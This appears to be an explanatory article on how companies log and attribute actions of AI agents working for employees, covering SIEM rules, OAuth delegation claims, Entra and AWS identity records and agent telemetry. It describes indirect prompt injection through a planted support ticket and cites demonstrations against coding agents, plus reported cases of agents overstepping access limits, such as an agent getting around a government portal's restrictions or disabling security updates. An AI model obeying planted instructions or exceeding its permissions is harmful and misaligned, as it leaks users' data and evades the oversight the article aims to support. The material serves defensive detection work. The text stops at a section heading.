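# How companies log, attribute and detect the actions of AI agents working for their employees

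## What a security team sees when an agent acts as an employee

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, to complete a task set in ordinary language. A delegated agent does this for a particular employee, using access that comes from that employee, so it can read the same mail and change the same files. Company systems record these actions, and a security team searches the records for signs of attack. The team has to establish who or what performed an action and for whom, which practitioners call attribution. It also has to determine whether an agent was working for its user or for a stranger.

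Both jobs are harder with agents than with ordinary software. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that a click on a button is a clear, checkable sign of what the user wanted. An agent may instead receive a typed sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, and the model has to work out what to do. The agent then makes tool calls, which are requests to something outside the model. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A session is one run of the agent, from the employee's request through all the tool calls that follow. According to Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, the same request can lead to different sequences of tool calls on different runs, so an investigator has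 no fixed sequence to compare a session with.

Employees delegate work to four main kinds of agent. A coding assistant, such as Claude Code or Cursor, reads and edits source code and runs commands on a developer's machine. A desktop agent does more general work with the files and applications on an employee's computer. A browser agent, such as Perplexity Comet or ChatGPT Atlas, clicks and types in web pages as a person would. A cloud agent runs on a vendor's servers and connects to company applications such as mail, document storage or the customer database. Microsoft Copilot Studio is one product for building cloud agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) divides its 30 systems a little differently, into 12 chat applications with extensive tools (including Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

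Which records exist depends largely on the form the agent takes. A coding assistant opens files and starts programs on a computer where the company may run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on the computer and can block it. A cloud agent may never touch that computer. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and bypass both endpoint and identity controls. Agents are also no longer used only by specialists. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 43% of organisations reported that more than half of their employees use agents regularly.

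### How an event becomes an alert

Security teams do much of their searching through a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects a company's logs and runs detection rules over them. A system logs an event, such as a login or a file download, as a line that usually contains a time, an account, an action, the object of the action and the outcome. The SIEM copies these lines from firewalls, computers and applications into one place and converts them to a common format. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) gives an example in which one product labels an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". Unless someone maps both labels to one field, a query on either will miss events from the other product.

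A detection rule is a stored query over this collection. A simple rule might look for twenty failed logins to an account followed by a successful one. The SIEM runs its rules on a schedule and raises an alert when events match. It can also compare new activity with a baseline, a statistical description of what an account usually does. An analyst then examines the alert and the events around it and judges whether it is real. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how security teams usually divide this work into tiers. The first tier sorts alerts, the second investigates the serious ones, and the most experienced analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attacks that no rule has caught.

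A SIEM's rules apply only to the logs it receives, so if it gets logs from only 10 of a company's 12 directory servers, no rule will fire on anything that happens on the other two. Rules that are too narrow miss attacks (false negatives), while rules that are too broad raise alerts when there is no attack (false positives). Analysts who see too many false positives start to miss the real alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate considers an excess of false positives the more common problem, because teams prefer to collect too much.

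Detection engineers write and maintain detection rules. They usually start with a sample of an attack and a sample of harmless activity, then write a query that matches the first and ignores the second. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, studied this process in two-hour workshops with 60 participants, most of them apparently cybersecurity students, and recruited three working professionals for comparison. Participants could check each draft rule against a few visible tests, while hidden tests measured how well it handled newer or rarer traffic. Many of the 3,146 valid rules they produced generalised poorly beyond the visible tests, and prior experience made surprisingly little difference to quality. The study covers only network traffic, but the method it documents requires the attack and the harmless activity to differ somewhere in the log, and with agents there may be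 no such difference.

### A ticket with hidden instructions

Suppose an employee, Dana, asks her agent to summarise a support ticket written by a stranger. The ticket contains an instruction, which Dana does not see, to read a credentials file holding passwords and keys for other systems and send the contents to an outside address. The agent opens the ticket, reads the file and sends the contents out. Dana's account has permission for all three tool calls, though she asked only for a summary.

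This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. It works because the model receives Dana's request and the ticket's text as one input and cannot reliably tell which sentences have her authority. An agent that follows an outsider's instructions instead of its user's is a hijacked agent. The attacker only needs a place to leave text that the agent will read, and does not need a password or a flaw in the company's login system.

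Researchers have demonstrated attacks similar to the Dana case. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, used a malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira to make Cursor send secrets out of a code repository. The researcher then tried to get credentials stored elsewhere on the computer, and found that Cursor's "External-File Protection" setting did not stop the agent from reading files there. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a second demonstration, in which the security firm Tenet sent a fake error report to Sentry, an error-tracking service. When a developer asked a coding agent to investigate, the agent treated a false "Resolution" section in the report as an instruction to run a software package that Tenet controlled.

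Those were tests, and Zenity's ran the agent in a mode called Auto-Run. Planted instructions have also been found outside tests. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden text for AI assistants, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The emails show that people are attempting this, but don't establish that it works. Not all senders are criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud provider had been sending agents prompts for local data as an anti-abuse measure, and now promises to stop.

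### Five histories behind one log line

Suppose the company's file store records the second of the agent's three tool calls like this:

`09:14:07 account=dana action=file.read object=credentials.txt result=success`

Any of five histories could lie behind that line.

1. Dana opened the file herself.
2. Her agent opened it because she had asked for something that required it, such as updating the settings of a program.
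3. Her agent overreached. Nobody told it to open the file, but the model treated this as a step towards finishing the task.
4. An outsider hijacked the agent, as in the ticket example.
5. A thief stole the agent's credentials and used them directly. The agent itself took no part.

Dana's name appears in every case because the access is hers. Some identity systems can record the agent beside the employee (delegation), while others record only the employee (impersonation). The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 68% could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity and 31% let agents run under human identities. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the result is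 stronger evidence that the problem is common than that the exact figure is 68%.

Official guidance treats the last three histories as current threats. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, came out on 30 April (NSA, 2026). Its example of hijacking is a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Its example of overreach is an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. On theft, it warns that companies leave agents' keys and tokens unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them badly.

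The guidance also gives an invented scenario in which a company grants a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record each step as the action of a trusted agent, so the company is slow to notice.

### Which cases an investigator has to separate

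The most important pair to tell apart, and the hardest, is an obedient agent and a hijacked one. The account, agent, computer and permissions can all be identical in both cases. The difference is where the instruction came from, which a log of actions does not record. SC Media gives the example of an agent that sorts support email, with its own credential and the narrowest possible permissions. A message arrives with a paragraph asking the agent to forward what it finds to an outside address, and the agent complies. No identity control has failed, because the attack did not have to get past one. Goli (2026) concludes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that companies must record what an agent read before it acted, or investigators will be able to list its actions without knowing what influenced them.

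Better attribution does not close this gap. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the SIEM maker Splunk, prove that when one agent works on two assignments at once and no log field identifies the assignment, an investigator cannot tell from the log which actions belonged to which assignment. The investigator could attribute a file read to either one, and the log would be the same. (The paper's six-event example fails to show this because the two divisions it compares are identical, but the proof holds because it requires only that a different division exist.) Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that attaches an assignment identifier to each tool call as it happens. Even then, they write, the record cannot show whether a deviation reflects intent, error or manipulation.

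Overreach and hijacking both take an agent beyond its request, but they call for different responses. After a hijack, an outsider may hold the data, and the planted text is still there for the next agent that reads the ticket. After an overreach, the company has to review its permissions and how people phrase tasks. An overreach can look like an attack when judged only by the agent's actions. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. Goli cites a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent researching spending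 on medicines got around the access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. The responsible agency heard about it twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

Revoking a stolen token stops the damage by shutting the thief out. After a hijack, revoking the agent's token stops that agent but leaves the ticket in place. A hijack can also lead to a theft. If Dana's credentials file holds a working key, whoever receives the file can log in without an agent, and the investigator then has two intrusions to trace.

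Distinguishing an employee from her obedient agent matters least when the security team is looking for an outsider, because both carry out her wishes. It matters a good deal when the employee is the suspect, or when she denies having opened a file. An action can be malicious even if the agent only did what the employee asked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs.

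### The dispute over existing methods

Practitioners disagree about how well their existing security tools still work. WWT, a technology reseller, makes the pessimistic case with a hypothetical five-minute log in which an agent reads a document, queries the customer database and then the personnel database, opens a ticket and sets up a cloud server. Every action is authorised, the account is valid, and no detection rule fires. WWT argues that rules examine single events, while the evidence is in the sequence of events and its purpose, so analysts will have to investigate what an agent was trying to achieve.

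The opposing camp starts from the insider threat, an employee who misuses legitimate access. Security teams already look for insiders by learning what is normal for each account and flagging departures from it. Sharad's *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep* calls the agent "A new entity type, not a new paradigm" and proposes the same steps with different data. The piece advertises training sessions from Splunk, which sells the product in question. Sharad does concede that teams will get too many false positives if they judge agents by human standards, and may miss anomalies if they treat agents as ordinary automation. The joint government guidance takes a similar view, advising companies to handle agent security within their existing frameworks, though it adds that controls designed for people do not always transfer.

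Neither side expects a single event to reveal much, though a baseline can flag a departure from an agent's usual behaviour, such as its first visit to the personnel database. The two sides disagree about whether an agent is comparable to a human insider. ISACA's *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat* partly supports both. It says that investigators' skills carry over, but that insider programmes assumed a person with a known identity, observable habits and a definable intent. A hijacked agent can go from ordinary work to theft and back within one session, with no grudge or money trouble to notice beforehand. Judging whether baselines and sequences can make up for that requires measuring how many hijacks they catch and how many harmless sessions they flag.

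## How identity systems record who acted

The file store can log the name of Dana's agent only if that name arrives with the request. Many business applications accept such requests through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Okta, AWS and other companies, describe how an agent should use it:

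1. The agent sends Dana's browser to the authorization server, the system that issues access. Dana signs in there, sees which permissions the agent wants and approves them.
2. The authorization server sends a code back to the agent through the browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, and proves its own identity with its own credential as it does so.
3. The agent attaches the token to its request for a file. The file store reads the token, checks the permissions in it and returns the file.
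4. The file store writes a log entry, using whichever parts of the token its developers chose to record.

An access token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is signed text made up of named fields called claims. In this scheme, the `sub` (subject) claim identifies Dana and the `client_id` claim identifies the agent. Other claims specify which application should accept the token (`aud`, for audience) and which permissions the token carries (`scope`). The agent never handles Dana's password.

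After Dana approves once, the agent can use the token for many requests until it expires. The authorization server therefore records that she allowed the agent to read files, but not that she wanted this particular file. Some agents also ask for approval in their own window before a risky step. Kasselman and colleagues do not count this approval as authorization unless the agent also passes it on to the authorization server. Otherwise, the identity system has no record of it.

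### Impersonation and delegation

The program that opens the file may not be the one Dana approved, because an agent often works through a tool or a second agent, which needs its own token. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., RFC 8693, January 2020) defines how a program trades one token for another. The program sends the authorization server a token that represents Dana (`subject_token`), and it can add a second token that represents itself (`actor_token`).

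If the program sends only Dana's token, the result is impersonation. The standard describes a program A that impersonates a user B as "indistinguishable from B in that context". The claims in the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-store",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "files.read"
}
```

The file store then has only one name to log:

`09:14:07 account=dana action=file.read object=credentials.txt result=success`

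If the program also sends its own token, the server can issue a token for delegation. The `act` (actor) claim then names the program acting for Dana:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-store",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-agent-17" }
}
```

`09:14:07 account=dana actor=ticket-agent-17 action=file.read object=credentials.txt result=success`

When one agent passes work to another, the actor claims nest. Suppose the agent that read the ticket asks a file-search agent to fetch the credentials file:

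```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-store",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent-4",
    "act": { "sub": "ticket-agent-17" }
  }
}
```

`09:14:07 account=dana actor=search-agent-4 via=ticket-agent-17 action=file.read object=credentials.txt result=success`

The outermost actor is making the request, and the most deeply nested one acted first. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and say applications must not consider them when deciding on access. But those actors may matter most to an investigator. In this example, the planted text hijacked the ticket agent, but a log that recorded only the current actor would list the search agent, which never saw the ticket.

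RFC 8693 covers tokens, not logs, so these lines show what a file store would log if its developers recorded every identity field. Delegation takes more work to set up than impersonation. The actor token is optional, and even when a program sends one, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names. A company that wants both names in its logs has to configure the agent, the authorization server and the application.

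The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If a security team revokes the token Dana's agent started with, the new token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra ID is an identity system that companies use to sign employees in to applications. In 2025 Microsoft launched Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in the same directory. It uses three main kinds of object. A blueprint is the template for an agent, and an agent identity is one running instance made from that template. An agent's user account lets the agent act as a user, with the kind of permissions that users delegate. This account is separate from the employee's, so a user recorded in a log can be an agent rather than a person.

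Microsoft built these objects on older ones. A blueprint resembles an app registration, the entry that defines an ordinary application, and an agent identity resembles a service principal, the account under which an application runs. The audit log, which records changes to the directory, still lists agent events under the older names. Creating an agent identity appears as "Add service principal", and creating an agent's user account appears as "Add user", as it does for a human user. An analyst has to read a separate property, `agentType`, to distinguish agent events from the others.

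| `agentType` value | What it marks |
|---|---|
| `notAgentic` | An ordinary user, application or service principal |
| `agenticApp` | An agent identity blueprint |
| `agenticAppInstance` | An agent identity |
| `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` | The service principal that represents the blueprint itself |
| `agentIDuser` | An agent's user account |
| `unknownFutureValue` | A placeholder for later additions, not for use |

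The property appears both on the identity that started an operation and on the identity that the operation changed, so an analyst can tell whether an agent created an account or an administrator created one for an agent.

A second property, `blueprintId`, links each agent identity to its blueprint, the template it was created from. Suppose Dana's company creates a separate agent identity for each of 200 support workers, all from one blueprint. All 200 identities then share a `blueprintId`. If an investigator finds that a planted ticket hijacked one of the agents, they can search for that value to find the other 199, which may well have the same weakness.

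Sign-ins are harder to follow because Microsoft splits them into four logs. The interactive log records sign-ins that users carry out themselves, and the non-interactive log records those that software makes on a user's behalf. The third log covers service principals, and the fourth covers managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials are managed by Microsoft's cloud.

These categories depend on how an account signs in, and an agent can sign in more than one way. An agent using permissions that a user delegated can appear among the user sign-ins. The same agent running a nightly job with its own permissions can appear among the service principals. An analyst who wants its whole history has to search all four categories. Microsoft has added an "is Agent" filter to help, and a set of agent properties on each sign-in record.

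Companies also have to adapt their own tools. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules and alerts do not recognise the new `agentType` values. Software that fetches audit records through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, must also include the header `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members` in its request to receive two of the values. One of these is `agentIDuser`, which labels the accounts that an analyst could most easily mistake for a person's.

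The word "impersonation" can be misleading here too. Red Canary, a security company, uses it when an Entra agent signs in through its own user account. That differs from impersonating Dana because the log shows the agent's account.

### Amazon's advice on separate identities

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, relies more on separating and naming identities than on a dedicated agent field. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises companies to create a separate role for each type of agent. A role is an identity that software or a person can take on to get a set of permissions. The guidance lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a mistake, because nobody can then tell the two apart in the audit log. It also recommends an organisation-wide rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people.

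AWS suggests making agents easy to find by giving them role names that begin with `agent-role-` and a tag, `PrincipalType: Agent`. The tag alone is unreliable because CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, shows such tags mainly for administrative calls in tagged sessions, and some services' events omit them. AWS therefore tells analysts to search by role name first and use the tag as a secondary filter. This works only if everyone who creates an agent follows the naming convention.

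AWS also distinguishes employees who administer its cloud from people who only use an application running there. Dana would probably be in the second group, which has no AWS identity. The agent works under its own role, and her name appears only in the claims of a token. CloudTrail can then identify the agent without identifying the employee, the reverse of what happens under impersonation. To recover Dana's name, the company has to keep the token's claims or a shared identifier that links to them.

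One of the token designs that AWS describes, a custom extension for its Cognito sign-in service, puts the agent in `sub` and the employee in a new claim called `onBehalfOf`. RFC 8693 puts the employee in `sub`. The same field can therefore refer to a person in one application's log and to software in another's:

| Token design | Claim naming the employee | Claim naming the agent |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693, impersonation | `sub` | none required |
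| RFC 8693, delegation | `sub` | `sub` inside `act` |
| Kasselman and colleagues | `sub` | `client_id` |
| AWS's Cognito extension | `onBehalfOf` | `sub` |

A SIEM that copies `sub` into its "user" field would attribute actions to Dana under the first three designs and to her agent under the last. Someone has to map each application's tokens separately, just as SIEM engineers already reconcile address fields that have different names.

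### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

Several groups are trying to make these records consistent. Much of this work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards such as RFC 8693. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless renewed. A working group may adopt a draft to develop it further, but adoption does not make it a standard. None of the agent drafts described here had become a standard by autumn 2026.

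The most general of these drafts, by Kasselman and colleagues, explains how to combine existing protocols without adding a new one. *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026), the minutes of a meeting on 3 June, records broad support for it from the IETF group on workload identity, meaning the identity of running software. A participant from the MCP side said that the question of how to authenticate agents came up in every conversation with large companies. Yaron Sheffer, another participant, objected that the draft "Feels more like shopping list of standards" and left unclear how its parts fit together. The group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September a working group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, had replaced the original.

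An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), would have identified the particular agent on the consent screen where Dana approves it to act for her. A new field in the request, `requested_actor`, would have tied the agent's name to her consent. No working group took up the draft, and it expired on 26 February 2026.

When Dana lets an agent application read her data in another application, the two normally connect directly, so the company's identity provider, the system where she signs in to both, has no record of the connection. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) propose routing the request through the identity provider. The agent application sends the provider proof that Dana has signed in and receives a signed grant naming her and the agent application. It then exchanges the grant for an access token at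 the target application, which can still refuse the request.

This would give a security team one place to see which applications hold access on an employee's behalf, but not what they do with it, because the target application issues the access token and receives the calls. The draft also removes the step in which Dana approves access at the target application, so the record contains a company policy decision where it might otherwise have contained her approval. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft. The revision of 21 May 2026 was still the latest on 22 October and was due to expire on 22 November unless renewed.

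The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published its paper on agent identity on 7 October 2025, according to the foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The paper makes recommendations and is not itself a standard. In it, South argues that delegation should replace impersonation. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate for simple cases, such as an agent using internal tools while its user waits, but they may be inadequate when an agent works across companies, runs long after the user has left, or serves several people at once.

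The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper of 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked for comments on auditing, on proving afterwards who did something, and on limiting prompt injection. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November NIST had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments, and a draft project description has yet to be published.

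### One agent, one task, one user

An investigator wants to know which running copy of an agent was doing which task for which employee. Some engineers object that token exchange, even done properly, does not record this. RFC 8693 has a field for naming the actor, but does not specify what kind of thing the actor is or how precisely to identify it.

A `client_id` may identify a product rather than a running copy of it, so 500 employees using the same coding assistant could all produce the same value. Conversely, South warns that MCP's method for letting agents register themselves creates large numbers of anonymous clients. An identifier for one of these gives an investigator little information. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards also lack a consistent way to mark whether an actor is a person, an agent or some other software.

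But RFC 8693 allows an authorization server to put a unique name such as `ticket-agent-17` in the actor claim. There is no agreed way to do this. McGuinness's individual draft proposed a common format in April and was due to expire on 1 November. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), an individual draft of 30 August, ties an identified agent instance to its user's consent without defining any new claims. If existing claims are enough for that, wider adoption would answer the first part of the objection.

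Recording the agent's task is harder. RFC 8693 reserves the actor claim for identity information, so a task description has to go elsewhere in the token. The Agent Authorization Profile, another individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes separate claims for the task, the chain of delegation and human oversight. A task identifier would remove the ambiguity that Mishra and Sharad proved, and would show that the agent read `credentials.txt` while summarizing the ticket, but not whether the summary required that file.

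Someone would also have to turn Dana's sentence, "summarise this ticket", into permissions before the agent starts. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step, but say the method is outside their draft's scope. If the planner grants permission to read every file Dana can open, the agent will have far more access than the task needs, even though the token is valid and the record accurate. In September 2026, subscribers to IETF mailing lists were debating a finer control that would tie each authorization to the exact arguments of a tool call. This could expose a request that someone altered on the way to the application, but it wouldn't detect that the agent itself had chosen the wrong file, because the arguments would still match.

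An agent in a shared chat channel may take requests from several employees with different permissions, and South finds no popular protocol that supports this. A token with one name in `sub` can attribute the work only to one of them or to an account that represents none of them. Long chains of agents also lose information, because nested actor claims list who passed the job on but not how much authority each agent gave the next.

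### Where the agent's name gets lost

All of this assumes that an agent asks for its own token, but many do not. The simplest shortcut, and perhaps the most common, is for employees to give agents their own passwords or keys. NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on the responses to the concept paper, calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable. Running an agent under the employee's local computer account has the same effect, because the computer records the agent's commands under the employee's name.

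A browser agent can skip the OAuth process. If Dana has already signed in to the customer database, an agent that clicks through its pages uses the session she started. The agent needs no consent screen, and the authorization server issues no token that could carry an actor claim, so a better token format would not help. South describes such agents as bypassing the authorization controls that companies place on APIs.

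When agents share a service account, the log records neither which agent acted nor which employee it acted for. A company may connect ten agents to its document store through one account called `svc-ai`, because that is quicker than registering each one. The log then lists all their actions under that name. AWS warns against sharing accounts this way because it complicates incident response. Static API keys, long-lived strings that let a program in without a user signing in, have a similar weakness. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and Kasselman and colleagues reject such keys for agents partly because they convey no identity.

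The switch to a shared account can happen partway through a chain. An agent may identify itself correctly to an MCP server, which then has to sign in to the application that holds the data. According to South, this second sign-in was not fully standardised in MCP as of October 2025 and often relied on custom code. If that code uses one account for everyone, the application's log shows only the MCP server, and Dana and her agent appear only in the MCP server's own log. An investigator then has to match the two logs by time, or by a request identifier if both systems recorded one.

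An application can also receive the agent's name and fail to record it. For example, Microsoft Entra marks agents in its audit and sign-in logs, but the Microsoft Graph activity logs do not distinguish them from other identities. According to Microsoft, requests from agents appear there as requests from applications, with the agent's identifier in the ordinary application column. An analyst can look up the identifier in the directory and find that it belongs to an agent, but the activity log contains no sign that the lookup is worth doing.

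Applications should avoid writing whole tokens into their logs because thieves could use stolen tokens. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard advice to store a token's identifier or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the token. But if the application saves only the hash, the actor claim survives only in whatever records the authorization server kept. It is safer to copy the employee's and agent's names into the log as separate fields and leave the token out.

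### A hijacked agent with a valid token

Suppose Dana's company fixes all of this, so that each agent has its own identity, every token names both the agent and the employee, and every application logs both. The log can then separate Dana's actions from her agent's. It can also help with stolen credentials if tokens work only for callers who prove they hold a secret key. NIST recommends this kind of protection, which stops a thief who copies the token but not the key from using it.

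An obedient agent, an overreaching one and a hijacked one would leave identical log entries, because every claim in the token is true in all three cases. Dana delegated access, the named agent made the request, and the permission covered the file. Kasselman and colleagues require companies to keep credentials away from the language model, so that planted text cannot make it reveal them. This is a useful defence against credential theft, but a hijacker can get a file's contents without seeing the token, because the software around the model attaches it to any permitted call the model makes.

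Narrow permissions can expose some hijacks by making the agent's requests fail. If Dana's agent could read only support tickets, the file store would refuse the request and could log the refusal, giving an analyst a reason to look at the session. However, an agent that overreached without being hijacked would cause the same refusal, and an attacker who asked only for other customers' tickets would not be refused.

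*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes an agent acting for a user as carrying the user's identity and intent into the work. The standards discussed here have a settled way to record the identity, but they record at most a list of permissions and perhaps a task label for the intent. The minimum audit record that Kasselman and colleagues propose includes the agent, the employee, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier for linking related events. It also includes the risk information behind a decision and any later withdrawal of access. It does not include the text of Dana's request or of the ticket that the agent read before it opened the file. Both passed through the agent product, so an investigator who needs them has to look there.

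## What agent products log and what they leave out

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, is a useful case to examine because Anthropic describes the product's records at length. Its typical user is also more like Dana than a programmer, since the vast majority of its use comes from outside engineering teams, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*.

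Cowork can export telemetry, the records that software automatically produces about what it does. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending these records to a collector, which is a server that can forward them to the company's SIEM.

### The events behind one request

Cowork emits an event at each step of a session. Four types matter most to an investigator:

- `user_prompt` marks a request from the employee.
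- `api_request` marks a call to the language model, with its duration and estimated cost.
- `tool_decision` records whether a tool call got permission, and where the decision came from.
- `tool_result` records whether the tool succeeded, how long it took and how large its output was.

One request can lead to many model and tool calls. Anthropic gives all the resulting events the same `prompt.id`, so an analyst can search for that value and list everything the agent did in response.

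Suppose Dana's agent is Cowork. She has connected it to the ticket system and a messaging service through MCP, and to a folder in the company's file store. The hijack would then produce events like these, written here with a few of the fields listed in Anthropic's *Monitoring*:

```
09:14:01 user_prompt    prompt.id=p-71 prompt_length=29
09:14:03 api_request    prompt.id=p-71 duration_ms=1900
09:14:03 tool_decision  prompt.id=p-71 tool_name=mcp_tool decision=accept source=user_permanent
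09:14:04 tool_result    prompt.id=p-71 tool_name=mcp_tool success=true tool_result_size_bytes=3180
09:14:06 api_request    prompt.id=p-71 duration_ms=2100
09:14:07 tool_decision  prompt.id=p-71 tool_name=Read decision=accept source=config
09:14:07 tool_result    prompt.id=p-71 tool_name=Read success=true tool_result_size_bytes=412
09:14:09 api_request    prompt.id=p-71 duration_ms=1800
09:14:10 tool_decision  prompt.id=p-71 tool_name=mcp_tool decision=accept source=user_permanent
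09:14:11 tool_result    prompt.id=p-71 tool_name=mcp_tool success=true tool_result_size_bytes=64
```

The file store's own log had a single line for 09:14:07, under Dana's name. These events also show that an agent read a file at that moment, six seconds after a 29-character request, and then called an outside tool. That is good evidence that Dana did not open the file herself.

However, all ten events carry Dana's `prompt.id`, including those that the planted text caused. The identifier shows which request was in progress when the agent acted, and an instruction inside a ticket does not get its own identifier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, also logs a `user_prompt` event on turns that the program starts itself, so the event does not always mean that a person entered a prompt.

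The `source` field records who or what approved each call. The value `user_temporary` means that the employee approved one call or granted access for the rest of the session. `user_permanent` means that she told the product not to ask again, which saves a standing permission. `config` means that the product decided without asking her, either because the tool is harmless or because of a company policy, a personal setting or the current permission mode. The field does not show which of these reasons applied.

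In Cowork, the field often doesn't distinguish a new approval from an old one. When a developer uses Claude Code interactively in a terminal, `user_permanent` appears only when the developer chooses to save a permission, and later calls under that permission appear as `config`. Cowork follows the rules for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for running the agent inside other programs. Under those rules, `user_permanent` appears for both the original choice and every later call that matches it. The event at 09:14:10 could therefore mean that Dana approved this message just before it was sent, or that she approved the messaging tool in March and never saw this call.

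Employees can also let Cowork approve calls automatically after a classifier checks them. These decisions appear in the log as `config`, and a second field, `classifier_verdict`, gives the result of the check. A "block" verdict is worth investigating, but a check that fails partway through can also produce one, so a run of blocks may come from an outage.

### What the default settings omit

Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector. That setting does not cover Claude Code, even in the Code tab of the same desktop application, so a company using both has to configure each separately.

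Even with a collector in place, current versions of Cowork send only metadata, like the events above, unless the company adds text by setting a key called `otlpContentCapture` on each employee's computer. Some older versions send text when the key is missing, so a company with a mixture of versions may hold prompts from some employees and not others without having decided to. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends only metadata for scheduled tasks in the cloud and for sessions that employees start on the web or in the mobile app, whatever the key's setting.

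| Missing by default | Where to find it | Question it leaves open after a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | `userPrompts` in the capture key | Did Dana ask for anything that required the file? |
| File paths, addresses and other tool arguments | `toolDetails` | Which file did the agent read, and where did it send the contents? |
| Names of MCP servers and tools | `toolDetails` | Which applications did the two `mcp_tool` calls reach? |
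| The rule behind a classifier's block | `toolDetails` | Did the classifier suspect data theft or something else? |
| The agent's reply | `assistantResponses` | What did the agent tell Dana it had done? |
| Text of the ticket | Session transcript only | Where did the instruction come from? |
| Date of a standing approval | No dedicated field | Did Dana see the call before it ran? |

With the first two gaps filled, an analyst could see that Dana asked for a summary and that her agent read a credentials file and sent something to an outside address. That looks like either overreach or a hijack. The ticket's text would help the analyst tell which, but Cowork's telemetry records only whether a tool call succeeded and how large its result was. Claude Code has an optional setting that adds file contents, command output and the results of MCP and web tools to its traces (linked records of a request's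 steps), up to 60 KB per item by default.

### Session transcripts

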